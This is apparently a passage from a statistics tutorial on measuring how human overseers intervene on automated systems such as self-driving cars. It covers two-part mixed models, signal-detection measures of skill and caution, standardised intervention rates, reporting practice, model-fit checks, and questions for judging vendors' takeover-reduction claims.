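The term may be necessary even if every overseer treats both systems alike. In the running example, moving from A to B, which has twice as many faults, raises the odds of an intervention by 16% for the cautious group and 51% for the trusting group. The relative increase is larger for the trusting group because its members seldom intervene needlessly. A model with a single system term would give an estimate between the two.

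### How often and how hard

A log may also record how strongly the overseer intervened, such as how far a driver pressed the brake. If we average this over all decisions, counting those without an intervention as zero, a driver who often brakes lightly can have the same average as one who rarely brakes but does so hard.

*Assessing Drivers' Trust of Automated Vehicle Driving Styles* (2021) avoided this with a *two-part mixed model*. In a driving simulator, people rode in a fully automated car and pressed a pedal to show dissatisfaction. The car drove aggressively, moderately or conservatively through four kinds of intersection, with or without a stop sign and with or without crossing traffic. One part of the model gives the probability that a person presses a pedal at all, and the other gives how hard they press when they do.

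The conservative driving style made people press the accelerator more often and harder, and the aggressive style made them brake more often and harder. How much the car's style differed from the person's own affected how often they braked, but had little effect on how hard.

If this holds on real roads, braking strength may depend less on the driver's preferences than the number of takeovers does, and could be a useful second measure. But participants in this experiment used the pedals to express an opinion, not to avoid a real crash. A driver who notices a danger late may also brake harder than one who notices it early.

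### Separating skill from caution

A mixed model puts everything about an overseer into one number, so it can't show whether someone intervenes often because they catch more faults or because they react to harmless events. Signal detection theory uses two numbers. With H for the catch rate and F for the needless-intervention rate, they are

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The first is the measure of skill used earlier. The threshold c measures caution, and a person with a lower c needs less evidence before intervening.

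| Overseers | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Trusting | 0.50 | 0.005 | 2.58 | 1.29 |

The thresholds confirm that the groups differ mainly in caution. If the trusting overseers kept their skill but adopted the cautious group's threshold, their catch rate would rise from 50% to 87%, and their needless-intervention rate from 0.5% to 7%. If they kept their threshold but gained the cautious group's skill, their catch rate would rise to only 57%. A company that wanted the trusting overseers to catch more faults should therefore start with instructions and incentives before paying for training in recognising faults.

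The two numbers can come from a mixed model too. The analyst codes each decision as x = ½ if it was a fault and x = −½ if it wasn't, and fits

z(probability of intervening) = −c + d′ × x,

with a separate c and d′ for each overseer, and for each system if necessary. Partial pooling then steadies the estimates for people with short records.

Fitting the model requires knowing which decisions were faults, including some where nobody intervened. We can estimate the hit rate H from planted faults and the false-alarm rate F from decisions that reviewers found faultless. Reviewers also need a standard for what counts as a fault. Langer and colleagues point out that anyone who applies signal detection to unfair outputs must first choose what counts as fair.

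Short records also make d′ imprecise. For an overseer who catches 18 of 20 planted faults, uncertainty in the catch rate alone gives d′ a margin of error of about 0.75, twice the gap between the two groups. If someone catches all 20, z(H) is infinite. A common correction, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of faults, which gives 20.5 / 21, or 98%. The same correction applies to F. A person with no needless interventions then gets an F of 0.5% if reviewers checked 100 faultless decisions and 0.05% if they checked 1,000, and this difference alone changes d′ by 0.7.

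The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for faults and faultless actions, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) calls the basic equal-variance model. Real faults may vary more, since some are glaring and others subtle. If the evidence for faults had 1.5 times the spread of the evidence for faultless actions, a person with H = 0.90 and F = 0.05 who then relaxed until F was 0.005 would still catch 75% of faults. Their calculated d′ would rise from 2.93 to 3.24 although their skill hadn't changed. That error is nearly as large as the gap in d′ between the two groups, so their difference in skill is doubtful, though their much larger difference in caution still holds.

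### A standardised intervention rate

Log-odds mean little to most readers. A *standardised intervention rate* is the rate each system would show if the same reference group of overseers watched it under the same conditions. The analyst chooses the group and the conditions, uses the model to predict the rate for every combination of them, and takes the average. For the running example this gives:

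| Reference group | A, per 1,000 decisions | B, per 1,000 decisions | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cautious | 58.5 | 67.0 | 1.15 |
| Half cautious, half trusting | 34.2 | 41.0 | 1.20 |
| All trusting | 10.0 | 14.9 | 1.50 |

The standardised rate ranks the systems correctly in every row, but none of the ratios is close to 2, the true ratio of faults. The rate still includes needless interventions and leaves out missed faults.

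A standardised rate can even rank systems wrongly. A system C might have 5 faults per 1,000 decisions but drive jerkily, so that the cautious overseers intervene at 6% of its faultless decisions instead of 5%. Its standardised rate with that group would be 64.2, worse than A's 58.5, although it has half as many faults. To get a fault rate, the analyst still needs catch rates and needless-intervention rates for each system.

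The same model can also give different intervention rates, depending on whether analysts calculate the rate for a typical overseer or the average across all overseers. If a typical overseer intervenes at 5% of decisions, and overseer effects have a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale, the average rate is about 7.3%, because the most cautious overseers raise the average more than the least cautious lower it. Analysts therefore need to state which rate they are reporting.

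### What to report and what to check

*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes an AI model's accuracy on the questions in one benchmark from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. It recommends that evaluators state which they mean and disclose the assumptions of their statistical model. Anyone who publishes an intervention rate should likewise say whether it covers only the drivers who took part or similar drivers in general. Buyers usually need the rate for similar drivers in general.

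Besides the standardised rate and its margin, a report should give each system's raw interventions and exposure, the number of overseers, how many watched more than one system, and how much the overseers differed. It should also describe the reference group and conditions, and give any measured catch rates.

Several checks can reveal that a model fits badly:

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
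| Count the overseers who watched each pair of systems | Very few, or none even indirectly |
| Read the software's warnings | It didn't settle on an answer, or it puts the spread between overseers at exactly zero |
| Compare predicted and actual interventions for each overseer, system and condition | Large gaps, especially several of the same kind |
| Compare each overseer's early and late decisions | A steady drift |
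| Replace random overseer effects with fixed ones | The difference between systems changes a lot |

For the third check, analysts often use standardised residuals, as *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does for human and AI raters. Suppose the model predicts that an overseer will intervene in 5% of 400 decisions, or 20 times, but the overseer intervenes 35 times. The standard deviation of the count is about 4.4, so the standardised residual is 15 / 4.4, or 3.4. Chance alone would rarely produce a value above 3.

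*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that common rater models assume severity doesn't depend on the order in which people rate, so drift is worth checking. High agreement between raters doesn't replace these checks. Sachdeva and Boudol found that language models agreed well about whether comments called for violence (alpha of 0.76), even though the answer categories for that question were not working in the intended order.

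In the Rasch tradition, analysts respond to a bad fit by investigating the raters or the questions, not by changing the model. Someone comparing two systems will often prefer to add the missing term, such as one for rain or a new display. Either way, the analyst should first look at the recordings behind the largest residuals.

Most readers will see only someone else's finished figure. Suppose a company announces that its new software needs 40% fewer takeovers per 1,000 miles than the old version. These questions are worth asking:

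1. Which takeovers count, and did the definition change between versions?
2. How many drivers tested both versions, and who decided which drivers tested which?
3. Were the roads, weather, display and instructions the same?
4. Does the margin of error allow for differences between drivers, or does it treat every mile as independent?
5. What share of faults did the drivers catch with each version, and how did the company measure it? If the catch rate fell from 90% to 54%, takeovers that answered real faults would drop by 40% with no improvement in the car.
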